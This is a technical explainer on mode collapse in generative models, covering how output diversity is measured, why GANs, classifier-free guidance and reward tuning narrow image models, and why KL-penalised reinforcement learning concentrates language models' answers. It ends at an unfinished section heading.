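# Mode collapse in generative models and its cost when the world or the model's beliefs change

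## What mode collapse is and how it is measured

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model returns a few typical outputs even though many good ones exist. Generative models are programs that produce images, text or other data resembling their training data. Researchers first used the term for a failure of adversarial image generators, and they now also use it for chatbots, whose stories and survey answers can be very similar to one another.

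*you are not immune to mode collapse*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an image model that learns to fill in a blank patch in photographs of animals. The missing animal is a dog in 70% of the photographs and a cat in 30%. Suppose the trained model draws a dog 95% of the time, and draws every dog well. No single picture would reveal a problem, but the pictures as a whole would include too few cats, 5% instead of 30%.

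### A model as a probability distribution

A generative model assigns a probability to every output it could produce, and this set of probabilities is called its distribution. Each time someone runs the model, it draws one output, called a sample, at random according to those probabilities. Considering only whether the animal is a dog or a cat, the animal model's distribution is 0.95 for dogs and 0.05 for cats. A mode is an output, or a cluster of similar outputs, that is more probable than those around it. Dogs are one mode of the animal model and cats are another, much smaller one.

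Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its own logarithm, with the sign changed: H = −Σ p log p. It is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when all outputs are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the 70:30 mixture has 0.88 bits and the 95:5 mixture has 0.29 bits.

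Users of a language model can change the spread directly, through a setting called temperature. The model builds its text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives each candidate token a score. It divides the scores by the temperature, T, and then turns them into probabilities with a function called softmax. Lowering T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. With only two candidates, temperature raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. If the animal model made its choice this way, its odds of 19 to 1 for a dog would fall to about 4.4 to 1 at T = 2, and would reach the desired 7 to 3 at roughly T = 3.5.

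Raising the temperature fixes the toy case, but it works less well in real models. It makes bad tokens more likely along with the neglected good ones, and Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Hivemind* that higher temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. Temperature also has little effect when a model is very lopsided. At odds of 9,999 to 1, doubling the temperature still leaves the favourite with 99% of the probability. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, calls the temperature setting useless in models that have lost their diversity. That is probably too strong as a general statement, since Jiang and colleagues removed some of the most extreme repetition at T = 2 with a sampling rule that discards improbable tokens.

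Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, whose distribution roughly imitates that text. All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers. Preference tuning moves the model toward answers preferred by people or by a model trained to judge answers. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that pass some test, such as reaching the right answer to a mathematics problem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. It reports that the base model learned from about 6 trillion tokens, and that its reasoning version was then trained on about 2.3 million example answers, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts.

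### Narrow compared with what

Mode collapse is defined relative to a target distribution, which is the spread of outputs that the model ought to match. A model whose outputs are 95 per cent dogs produces too many if the target is 70 per cent, but too few if the target is a kennel club's catalogue, which shows only dogs. Mode collapse means that a model concentrates its outputs on fewer modes than the target has, or puts much more of its probability on the largest of them than the target does. The opposite fault, outputs more varied than the target, is over-dispersion. The target might be the training photographs, or the answers that a human population gives to the same question. Researchers who want to know what post-training did often use the base model as a stand-in for the target.

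A model can give the same answer every time without having collapsed. When asked for 7 × 8, it should always say 56, which matches a target with a single mode. Similarly, if a model gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, it can answer "probably" every time. This is usually more helpful than saying "yes" four times out of five and "no" the other time.

A raw drop in diversity can come from either kind of narrowing, and in practice the two occur together, because a weak model makes many different mistakes and better training removes them. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate them by drawing 16 outputs per prompt and measuring diversity first among all 16, then among only the correct ones. On a benchmark of instructions with checkable format constraints, about 83% of the lost diversity was still missing among the correct answers. On a set of short Python problems the figure was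 38%, so most of the apparent narrowing there came from the removal of errors.

Mode collapse is different from overfitting and model collapse. An overfitted model has learned its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. An overfitted animal model might still reproduce every cat in its training set, with cats making up the correct 30% of its output. A mode-collapsed model no longer produces most cats, including those in its training set. Model collapse is degradation over successive generations of models that learn from other models' outputs. It can end in mode collapse, but mode collapse can also occur in a model that has never been trained on another model's output.

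Variety can be measured for one prompt or across prompts. Requesting "a pet" a hundred times and counting the cats tests variety for one prompt. Requesting a hundred different scenes, once each, tests variety across prompts, which is low if a golden retriever appears in the farmyard, on the sofa and in the harbour. A good translation program has almost no variety for one prompt and a great deal across prompts. A model that ignored its instructions and always chose between the same two animals with 70:30 odds would have exactly the right spread for "a pet", but it would produce those two animals for every other prompt too. Training can affect both kinds of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Kirk and colleagues that tuning on human feedback reduced both in summarisation but made no meaningful difference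 in instruction following. The measures below hold the prompt fixed.

### Counting matches

The simplest measure asks how often two independent samples for one prompt turn out the same. Two dogs come up with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and two cats with probability 0.3 × 0.3. In general the collision probability is the sum of the squared probabilities:

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

For the target this is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. For the model it is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905.

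The inverse of the collision probability is easier to interpret. If K answers are equally likely, two samples match with probability 1/K, so the inverse is K. If the probabilities are unequal, the inverse is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would give the same collision probability. The target has 1/0.58 = 1.72 effective animals. The model has 1/0.905 = 1.10, so by this measure it produces little more than one animal, although it still draws cats.

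Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the target's to get the collision ratio, R. A value of 1 means the model is as varied as the target, a value above 1 means mode collapse, and a value below 1 means over-dispersion. Here R = 0.905/0.58 = 1.56. If the model had drawn dogs and cats equally often, R would be 0.5/0.58 = 0.86.

They also applied the collision ratio to people's answers in three large opinion surveys, among them the General Social Survey of American adults. They sorted the respondents into demographic groups and, for each question and group, computed the share of pairs of distinct respondents who had picked the same answer. They then gave four small instruction-tuned language models the same question, with the group described as a persona, and read the models' probabilities for the answer options. Before any tuning on survey data, three of the four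 models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, where 2.92 corresponds to roughly a third of the human variety. The fourth model started much closer to 1. Variety relative to a target thus depends on the model and the task, and the toy case's ratio of 1.56 is lower than the medians of three of these models.

The ratio R measures how concentrated the model's answers are, but not which answers they are. If the model in the animal example swaps the target's shares and draws 30% dogs and 70% cats, its collision probability is again 0.58 and R is exactly 1, though the model is badly wrong. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a stricter comparison. It is the average of log(p/q) over outputs drawn from the target, where p is the target's probability for an output and q is the model's. It is zero only when the two distributions agree everywhere. The divergence is 0.32 for the 95:5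 model and slightly worse, at 0.34, for the model with the swapped shares.

Skobelev and colleagues prove a link that runs in one direction. The gap between the two collision probabilities is never larger than the square root of the KL divergence:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

In the animal case the gap is 0.325 and the bound is 0.57. A model that is close to the target in KL divergence must therefore have about the right variety. The converse is false, because a model can have a collision ratio of 1 and still have learned the wrong distribution.

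### When no two outputs are identical

Two five-hundred-word stories will almost never match word for word, so the exact collision probability is close to zero for both people and models. A more useful measure scores the similarity of each pair of samples from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. For computer programs, Skobelev and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. Compared with accepted human solutions, their two Qwen models began over-dispersed and their two Gemma models began collapsed, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models.

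For ordinary prose, the usual tool is an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as arrows in space. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests drawn from real chatbot use, then averaged the similarity over all pairs. In 79% of cases the average was above 0.8. When they compared responses from different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The first comparison measures repetition within one model, while the second measures similarity across models, which switching models would not fix.

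A similarity of 0.8 is far above the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by responses to unrelated requests, but Jiang and colleagues offer that range only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison, using pairs of responses to the same request that express different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. Answers to one question share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, all of which raise their embedding similarity. The same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* still pass 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains. But none of these researchers collected human answers to the same requests, so there is no target distribution to compare with the model's. The 79% figure therefore shows that the responses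 resemble one another, but not how far they have collapsed.

Averaging dissimilarity over pairs can also hide duplicates. Suppose 100 outputs form 20 groups of five exact duplicates, with no resemblance between groups. Four-fifths of the outputs are redundant, but the average dissimilarity over all pairs, counting each output against itself, is 0.95, compared with 0.99 for 100 completely dissimilar outputs. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) found that one molecule generator ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity even though it produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

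Their Vendi score repairs this by extending the effective number of answers to things that are partly alike. Take n samples and write the similarity of every pair into an n × n table, with 1s on the diagonal. Divide the table by n and compute its eigenvalues, which for such a table are non-negative and add up to 1, as probabilities do. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

VS = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

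With two samples of similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated samples (s = 0) score 2, and two identical ones (s = 1) score 1. At s = 0.5 the score is 1.75, and at s = 0.8 it is 1.38. The 20 groups of duplicates correctly score 20, and the all-different set scores 100. Friedman and Dieng also scored image captions in sets of five. Human captions scored 4.88, while captions from a standard decoding method scored about 3.

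If similarity is 1 for two animals of the same species and 0 otherwise, the Vendi score of the 70:30 mixture is 1.84 and that of the 95:5 mixture is 1.22. These differ from the 1.72 and 1.10 above because entropy gives small shares more weight than squaring does. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the choice into a family of scores, each with an order q that sets how much rare items count. For the animals the family gives:

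| Order q | Equivalent to | Target, 70:30 | Model, 95:5 | Target ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | number of species that appear at all | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | exponential of the entropy | 1.84 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| 2 | inverse of the collision probability | 1.72 | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| infinite | inverse of the largest share | 1.43 | 1.05 | 1.36 |

A count of species does not detect this fault. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for judging diversity and the infinite order for catching duplicates. Low orders are sensitive to rare modes, but they also depend on outputs so infrequent that a modest sample may not contain them.

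The Vendi score needs no target, which makes it convenient but easy to misuse. Random noise scores very well on it, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing it with a measure of quality. Detecting mode collapse also requires computing the score for the target and comparing the two. The score reflects only the differences that the similarity function measures. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections in which they controlled the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, and how far apart the categories were. (The animal model fails only on evenness.) The average distance between pairs is the most widely used measure, but it did worse than several others, including the Vendi score, and the team advises against it. A measure based on graph entropy did best overall. The results depended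 heavily on the embedding model, and with one trained to detect style, no measure could recover differences in topic. Each test collection held 10,000 items, and the real text was Wikipedia sentences, so the ranking may not fully hold for 50 answers to one prompt.

Tuned language models can keep their wording varied while their content converges. Older measures count distinct words and short phrases, which has little to do with how many ideas a set of texts contains. The entropy of a text is the entropy of its idea plus the average entropy of the wording given the idea. Training can reduce the first and increase the second. Karouzos and colleagues found this with creative-writing prompts. Between the base model and the finished reasoning version of Olmo 3, a score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The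 effective number of stories, out of 16, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, lower than the 1.0 recommended for the base model, which may have made the base model's phrasing more repetitive and probably reduced the variety of its content too.

Researchers can also measure diversity without embeddings by labeling the ideas in each response. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, collected 750 responses, and had a language model record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, but the entropy-based effective number of comparisons was still 6.23, largely because 132 responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, it was 1.86. The difference comes from whether a list of suggestions counts as one answer or as many.

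None of these measures assesses the quality of an output. In the Olmo 3 comparison, the language model that served as judge preferred the narrower stories to the base model's in more than 97% of pairings, and the animal model's dogs were assumed to be excellent. A reader's comment under *you are not immune to mode collapse* suggests that collapse is bad in itself in two situations, when the underlying reality shifts and when the beliefs behind the specialisation were incorrect to begin with. This claim is narrower than the general complaint about sameness, and it can be examined.

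## How image models lose diversity

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014, and researchers soon noticed mode collapse in it. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator takes one image, either a training photograph or the generator's work, and outputs the probability D that it is a real photograph. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, give the usual objective, where G(z) is the generated image and E stands for an average:

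min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is high when the discriminator accepts photographs, and the second is high when it rejects generated images. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise the sum and updating the generator to lower it, with the other network held fixed each time.

For any generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data is the distribution of the photographs and p_G is the generator's. In the animal example, dogs appear in 70% of the photographs and 95% of the generator's flawless images. The best discriminator then outputs 0.42 for a dog and 0.86 for a cat, because an image of a cat is much more likely than one of a dog to be a photograph.

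The generator starts to lose diversity when it trains against those fixed scores. Its loss is an average over its own images, so it does best by producing only the highest-scoring item. Drawing 30% cats would match the photographs exactly, but drawing 100% cats gets a better result because the discriminator scores each image separately, regardless of how many cats the generator has already drawn. If the generator switches entirely to cats, the retrained discriminator gives cats 0.23 and dogs 1, so the generator now does best by drawing only dogs. After the next round, dogs get 0.41 and cats get 1, and the generator switches back to cats.

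In practice each update moves the generator only part of the way, which Metz and colleagues call "a partial collapse towards a delta function". A delta function is a distribution with all its probability on one point. The objective itself is sound. If the discriminator reached its optimum after every tiny change in the generator, the generator would minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero only at the correct 70:30 split. But finding the optimal discriminator at every step would take far too much computation.

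Metz and colleagues demonstrated the cycle on points in a plane. Their training data came from eight Gaussian clusters spaced around a ring, which made it easy to see which modes the generator had covered. The standard GAN put significant probability on only one cluster at a time, and it rotated around the ring during training without settling. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) repeats the test with six clusters, and the standard GAN again recovered one cluster at a time. Both experiments used very simple networks, so they are weak evidence of how often a large GAN fails in this way.

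### Early remedies

Salimans and colleagues proposed minibatch discrimination in 2016 so that the discriminator would not judge each image in isolation. Along with each image, the discriminator receives a measure of how closely it resembles the others in its batch. It can then reject a batch of near-identical cats even if each cat looks realistic.

Unrolling addresses the problem of training the generator against a fixed discriminator. Before each generator update, Metz and colleagues calculated how the discriminator would change over its next few training steps and included that reaction in the generator's loss. The loss then penalizes moving all the output to one cluster, because the discriminator would soon learn to reject that cluster. With ten unrolled steps, the generator spread out over the whole ring. The team also built a dataset with 1,000 modes by stacking three handwritten digits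 in every combination. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, the standard GAN produced about 31 of the 1,000 combinations, and the GAN with ten unrolled steps produced 327. When the discriminator was half the generator's size, the figures were 628 and 817. Doubling the discriminator's size helped more than unrolling did.

The Wasserstein distance, which Arjovsky and colleagues brought into GAN training in 2017, helps when the discriminator has become too good. If generated images and photographs do not overlap, a perfect discriminator rejects every generated image with equal confidence, and the generator gets no signal about which changes would help. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, however close the generated images are to photographs. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution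 into the other, so it falls steadily as the images improve. Researchers can therefore train the discriminator close to its optimum before each generator update, which weakens the cycle.

### Why diffusion models cover more modes

These remedies are now mostly history, because diffusion models and the closely related flow matching models have displaced GANs in most image generation. Both learn to remove noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set out the flow matching version. It mixes a training image x₀ with pure noise x₁ to get a partly noisy image x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and trains a network v to predict the direction from image to noise. The loss is the squared error, averaged over all training images, noise samples and noise levels:

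L = E‖(x₁ − x₀) − v(x_t, t)‖²

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the predicted directions backwards in small steps.

A diffusion model's loss averages over the training images, while a GAN generator's loss averages over the images it generates. The GAN's generator can therefore avoid any penalty for cats by never generating them. But 30% of the diffusion model's training images are cats regardless of what it would generate, so a network that had learned only dogs would make large errors on those images. Diffusion training also has no discriminator that keeps changing. These differences are a good reason to expect wider coverage, but they don't guarantee it, because a rare kind of image contributes little to the average and a network of limited size may learn it badly.

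A model that covers its training data widely also reproduces the data's imbalances. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on a public set of about 12 million captioned pictures. They compared how strongly attributes such as a bowl's material featured in the training pictures and in the model's output, and found a correlation of 0.85. There were exceptions. Notably, the model rarely drew flying birds unless prompted to, though they were fairly common in the training pictures.

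### How guidance narrows them again

A text-to-image model should sample from p(x|c), the distribution of images x that fit a prompt c. When a diffusion model samples from its learned version of this distribution, the pictures are often incoherent and unfaithful to the prompt. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) call the reasons unclear in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. To improve the pictures, almost all text-to-image diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt.

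At each step the model estimates the gradient of the log probability, known as the score, which points toward more probable images. It makes this estimate once with the prompt and once without, then combines them using a guidance weight w:

guided score = w ∇log p(x|c) + (1 − w) ∇log p(x)

At w = 0 the model ignores the prompt, and at w = 1 it samples normally. Above 1 it also moves away from what it would draw with no prompt, and *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022), a tutorial, notes that this makes the samples less diverse. The combined score is the gradient of the log of a new density, proportional to

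p(x)^(1−w) p(x|c)^w

By Bayes' rule, this is also proportional to p(x) p(c|x)^w. So guidance favours images whose prompt a viewer could most easily guess, and these tend to be typical.

If a model's images for the prompt "a pet" are 70% dogs and 30% cats, and dogs and cats are equally likely without a prompt, then guidance with w = 3 changes the odds to 0.7³ to 0.3³, or 12.7 to 1. The split becomes about 93:7, and the collision ratio against the original 70:30 is 1.49. In this case, guidance has exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third.

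This result depends on the equal unconditional odds. If the model also drew 70% dogs without a prompt, the two factors would cancel and guidance would leave the split at 70:30. If it drew 90% dogs without a prompt, the same w = 3 would reduce dogs to about 14% and make cats the dominant mode. Guidance amplifies whatever the prompt makes more likely, which may not be the most common answer.

The 93:7 ratio is also approximate, because real samples do not exactly follow the density above. The formula holds at each noise level separately, but adding noise to the combined density does not give the combination of the noisy densities, so the sampling steps do not lead to the combined density as they would in ordinary diffusion. Bradley and Nakkiran worked out a case with bell curves in which the prompt's distribution has variance 1 and the unconditional one has variance 2. At w = 3 the formula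 gives a variance of 0.5, but a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces 0.39, and a standard deterministic sampler produces 0.25. In this case guidance narrows the output more than the formula suggests, though their other example shows that it can also shift and distort a distribution.

For the deterministic sampler, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact correction. They multiply the density by

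exp(−½ w(w − 1) ∫ g² ‖∇log p(x|c) − ∇log p(x)‖² dt)

where g sets the rate of noise and the integral follows the path that leads to the image. For w above 1, the factor penalises images whose paths cross regions where the scores with and without the prompt differ greatly. In the pet example, the true split therefore depends on the paths to dogs and to cats, and not only on the odds at the end. Jiang and Ma also show that a constant w puts far more weight on the noisiest steps. They propose a schedule that reduces guidance there, and they report a better balance of diversity and fidelity on three versions of Stable Diffusion, all of them older models.

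### What recent measurements find

Teotia and colleagues measured the effect of guidance on a 1.9-billion-parameter model. They gave it prompts that leave an attribute open, such as "A table in a living room", and used a vision-language model to rate how strongly each possible option, such as each material or colour, appeared. Their diversity measure is 1 minus the average imbalance between attributes. Raising the guidance weight from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered diversity from 0.839 to 0.802. It also made the model better at drawing attributes that the prompt did specify, raising that score from 0.261 to 0.315, which is why developers accept the loss of diversity.

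The team also compared four models at the same guidance weight of 7.5. Diversity fell from 0.815 for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to 0.785 for FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion. The models differ in training data and design as well as size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size. The measure also treats equal shares for every attribute as ideal. All four models drew mostly passenger aeroplanes and few military ones, and it counts this as a lack of diversity even if real aeroplanes, or photographs of them, are similarly imbalanced. In most such cases the models could draw the missing kind on request, so they had kept those modes but gave them little probability by default.

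A larger study with human raters found a different trend. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues collected 24,591 ratings of five models for *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025). Raters saw two sets of eight images of an object such as an apple, counted the distinct colours in each set, and then chose the more diverse set. The newer models, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, were either significantly more diverse than their competitors or no less diverse, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not beat any competitor.

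The two results are compatible because they cover different models and use different measures. Teotia and colleagues measured balance, while the raters counted how many kinds appeared. In small sets, a count can still pick up some imbalance, but it is less sensitive to moderate imbalances. If a model draws cats 5% of the time and another animal the rest, only about a third of its eight-image sets would contain a cat. At a 70:30 split, 94% of sets would contain both animals.

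Albuquerque and colleagues also found that people judge diversity poorly unless they are told which attribute to consider. In a pilot with known answers, raters who weren't told were right 30% of the time with sets of four images, and those who were told were right 82.5% of the time. The Vendi score, with a suitable embedding, agreed with human judgements about 65% of the time, rising to 80% when the two models were further apart. A small difference in Vendi scores between two image models is therefore not good evidence that people would see a difference.

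### Reward tuning brings back per-image scoring

Developers increasingly tune finished image models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each image. The reward may come from a rule, such as whether the picture contains the requested number of objects, or from a network that predicts human preferences. *Flow-GRPO* introduced a widely used method. For each prompt the model generates a group of images by a randomised version of its usual steps, and a reward function scores every image. Training then makes the steps behind an image more likely or less likely according to its advantage:

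advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The method compares only the rewards within a group, not the images themselves. If all the images show the same woman from the same angle, none of them loses any reward for it.

This recreates the weakness of the GAN's generator. Training again averages over the model's own outputs, and scores them singly. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, make the argument by dividing a model's images into modes, where mode k has share p_k and average reward r_k. The expected reward is Σ p_k r_k, which is highest when the best mode has everything. In their idealised account of training, each share changes at the rate

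dp_k/dt = p_k (r_k − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward over all images. A mode that is above average grows and the others shrink, until one remains. The losing images need not be bad. If dogs earned 0.1 more than cats on average, a 70:30 split would reach 95:5 after 21 units of training time, and a gap of 0.01 would lead to the same place ten times more slowly.

Developers usually preserve diversity with a KL penalty on how far the model moves from a reference model, here the image model before reward tuning. They tune language models with the same kind of objective. In *Flow-GRPO*, a model tuned on predicted human preferences without the penalty kept its image quality, but its visual diversity collapsed. With a well-chosen penalty, the model reached a similar reward and kept its diversity, but training took longer.

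*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out two limits of this protection. First, as the penalty's weight approaches zero, the best policy gets closer to generating only the image with the highest reward. Second, the penalty depends on images that the model still generates, so once the model stops drawing cats, almost nothing in training would bring them back.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared FLUX.1-dev before and after tuning it with several methods, all using the same reward model trained on human preferences. They tested the results on prompts that explicitly request different faces, styles, layouts and lighting. In the first three columns of numbers, higher means more diverse.

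| Model | Style coverage | Layout spread | Photographic variety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before tuning | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align (the team's own) | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

The two methods that reached the highest reward lost the most diversity, and Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of its style coverage. Since the prompts included the desired style, this is a loss of variety across prompts. The tuned model often produced the same glossy look even when the user had asked for black and white, which is worse than defaulting to one style when the user hasn't specified any.

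Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward model's bias towards smooth, glossy pictures. D²-Align learns a correction for that bias and still scores each image on its own, yet its images were slightly to considerably more diverse than the original model's. Collapse across prompts therefore seems to depend heavily on which images the reward model scores highly. This doesn't rule out collapse within a single prompt, where even an unbiased reward would favour whichever mode had the higher average score.

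### DiverseGRPO

DiverseGRPO, which its developers presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, changes the reward so that an image's value depends on the rest of its group. For each prompt it measures the visual distance between every pair of images with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of similarity, and sorts the images into clusters. An image in a cluster of n_k images, out of N in total, receives

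reward = quality + λ √(N/n_k)

with λ = 0.7 in the main experiments. In a group of 19 dogs and one cat, the square root is 4.47 for the cat and 1.03 for each dog, so the lone cat earns a large bonus. Averaged over the group, the bonus is proportional to Σ √p_k, which is largest when the clusters are equal. The total is no longer a simple weighted average, and its maximum need not lie at a single mode. If dogs earned 0.1 more in quality than cats, the two rewards would balance at about 55% dogs instead of 100%.

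However, the bonus favors equal shares. A group of 14 dogs and 6 cats would match the photographs exactly, but each cat would still receive a larger bonus than each dog. For two equally good modes, the method pushes toward a 50:50 split, which is over-dispersed if the correct split is 70:30.

The other component of *DiverseGRPO* changes when the KL penalty applies. The paper reports that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity, because those steps set the image's composition. The usual KL penalty divides the distance from the reference model by the noise variance, which is largest in those steps, so the penalty is weakest in the steps that affect diversity most. *DiverseGRPO* drops the division, applies the penalty to the first four steps and removes it from the rest.

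The team compared their method with Flow-GRPO on two image models and two reward models. Average DreamSim distance rose from 0.128 to 0.152 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the PickScore reward, a gain of 18.8%, and by 13.9% in each of the other two combinations they tried. Quality scores were level or slightly higher. The CVPR abstract summarises this as a gain of 13% to 18% in semantic diversity. (A survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), attributes the gain to the Vendi score, but the original results use DreamSim.)

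The baseline is weak because the team ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, arguing that the penalty slows quality improvement too much for a fair comparison. The team also didn't report the DreamSim distance of the untuned models, so readers can't calculate what fraction of the lost diversity the method saved. The training curves show that diversity still falls with the method, but more slowly.

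*Beyond the Dirac Delta* changes the reward more cautiously, adding a diversity bonus in a form that, by the team's theorem, leaves the best policy unchanged. It combines this bonus with random variation in the prompts and a filter for outlying images. The team reports 4% to 81% more diversity than competing methods at equal reward. But because the best policy is unchanged, it still produces a single image when there is no KL penalty, and the team accepts that its method mitigates collapse during training without guaranteeing to eliminate it.

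## Why preference tuning and reinforcement learning narrow a language model

Reward tuning narrows a language model for much the same reason that it narrows an image model: the reward scores each answer separately. In its simplest form, training maximises the average reward of the model's own answers:

J(π) = E[r(y)]

Here π is the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, y is an answer drawn from it, and r(y) is that answer's reward. As with images, this average is highest when the answer with the highest reward has all the probability. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any split of the probability among them gives the same average, even if one answer gets all of it.

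Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this problem distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They distinguish it from two better-known faults of reinforcement learning, a lack of exploration and a badly chosen reward. A model that had tried every possible answer would still end up with only one, and if the reward ranked every joke exactly as people do, the optimal model would still tell only the top-ranked joke. They concede that users of translation or summarisation may want only the best output, but even then a full distribution is useful because it shows how uncertain the model is.

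### The optimum with a KL penalty

Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The reference model is π_ref, and β sets how much it costs to move away from it. The divergence here is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the tuned model's own answers. Substituting it into the objective and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β E[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

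The product inside the last logarithm isn't yet a distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing by its sum, Z, fixes that:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every model, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The unique optimum is therefore π*, the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalised. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

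Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. They conclude that the penalty avoids distribution collapse and maintains the original model's diversity. The amount of diversity it maintains depends on β. Suppose a reference model, when asked to name a pet, says "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30%, and "dog" earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 1, the optimal model says "dog" 72% of the time. At β = 0.05, it says "dog" 94.5% of the time, which is almost the 95:5 split of the collapsed animal model.

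### Comparing two answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examine this optimum in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper accepted at the ICLR conference in 2026. They compare two answers at a time, which cancels Z:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, only the reward term remains. With β = 0.001, a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times more likely. The penalty preserves variety only among answers whose rewards differ by no more than roughly β.

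If the rewards are equal, the second term disappears and β no longer matters. This is usual in mathematics training, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0. If the reference model uses one valid method 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. Lowering β removes wrong answers, but the ratio between the two correct methods stays at 15 to 1.

Whether a 15:1 ratio counts as mode collapse depends on the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues call an optimum multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and by that standard 15:1 is too narrow. But if the target is the reference model's mix of correct answers, the optimum matches it exactly and has a collision ratio of 1. The equal-reward result shows that training will not correct an imbalance, but not that reaching the optimum would make it worse.

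When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75, and an answer that is about 6.7 times rarer has a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at β = 0.132, and the higher-reward answer is more likely only below that value. With more than two answers, generally no value of β makes them all equally likely.

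### Whether the direction of the KL divergence is to blame

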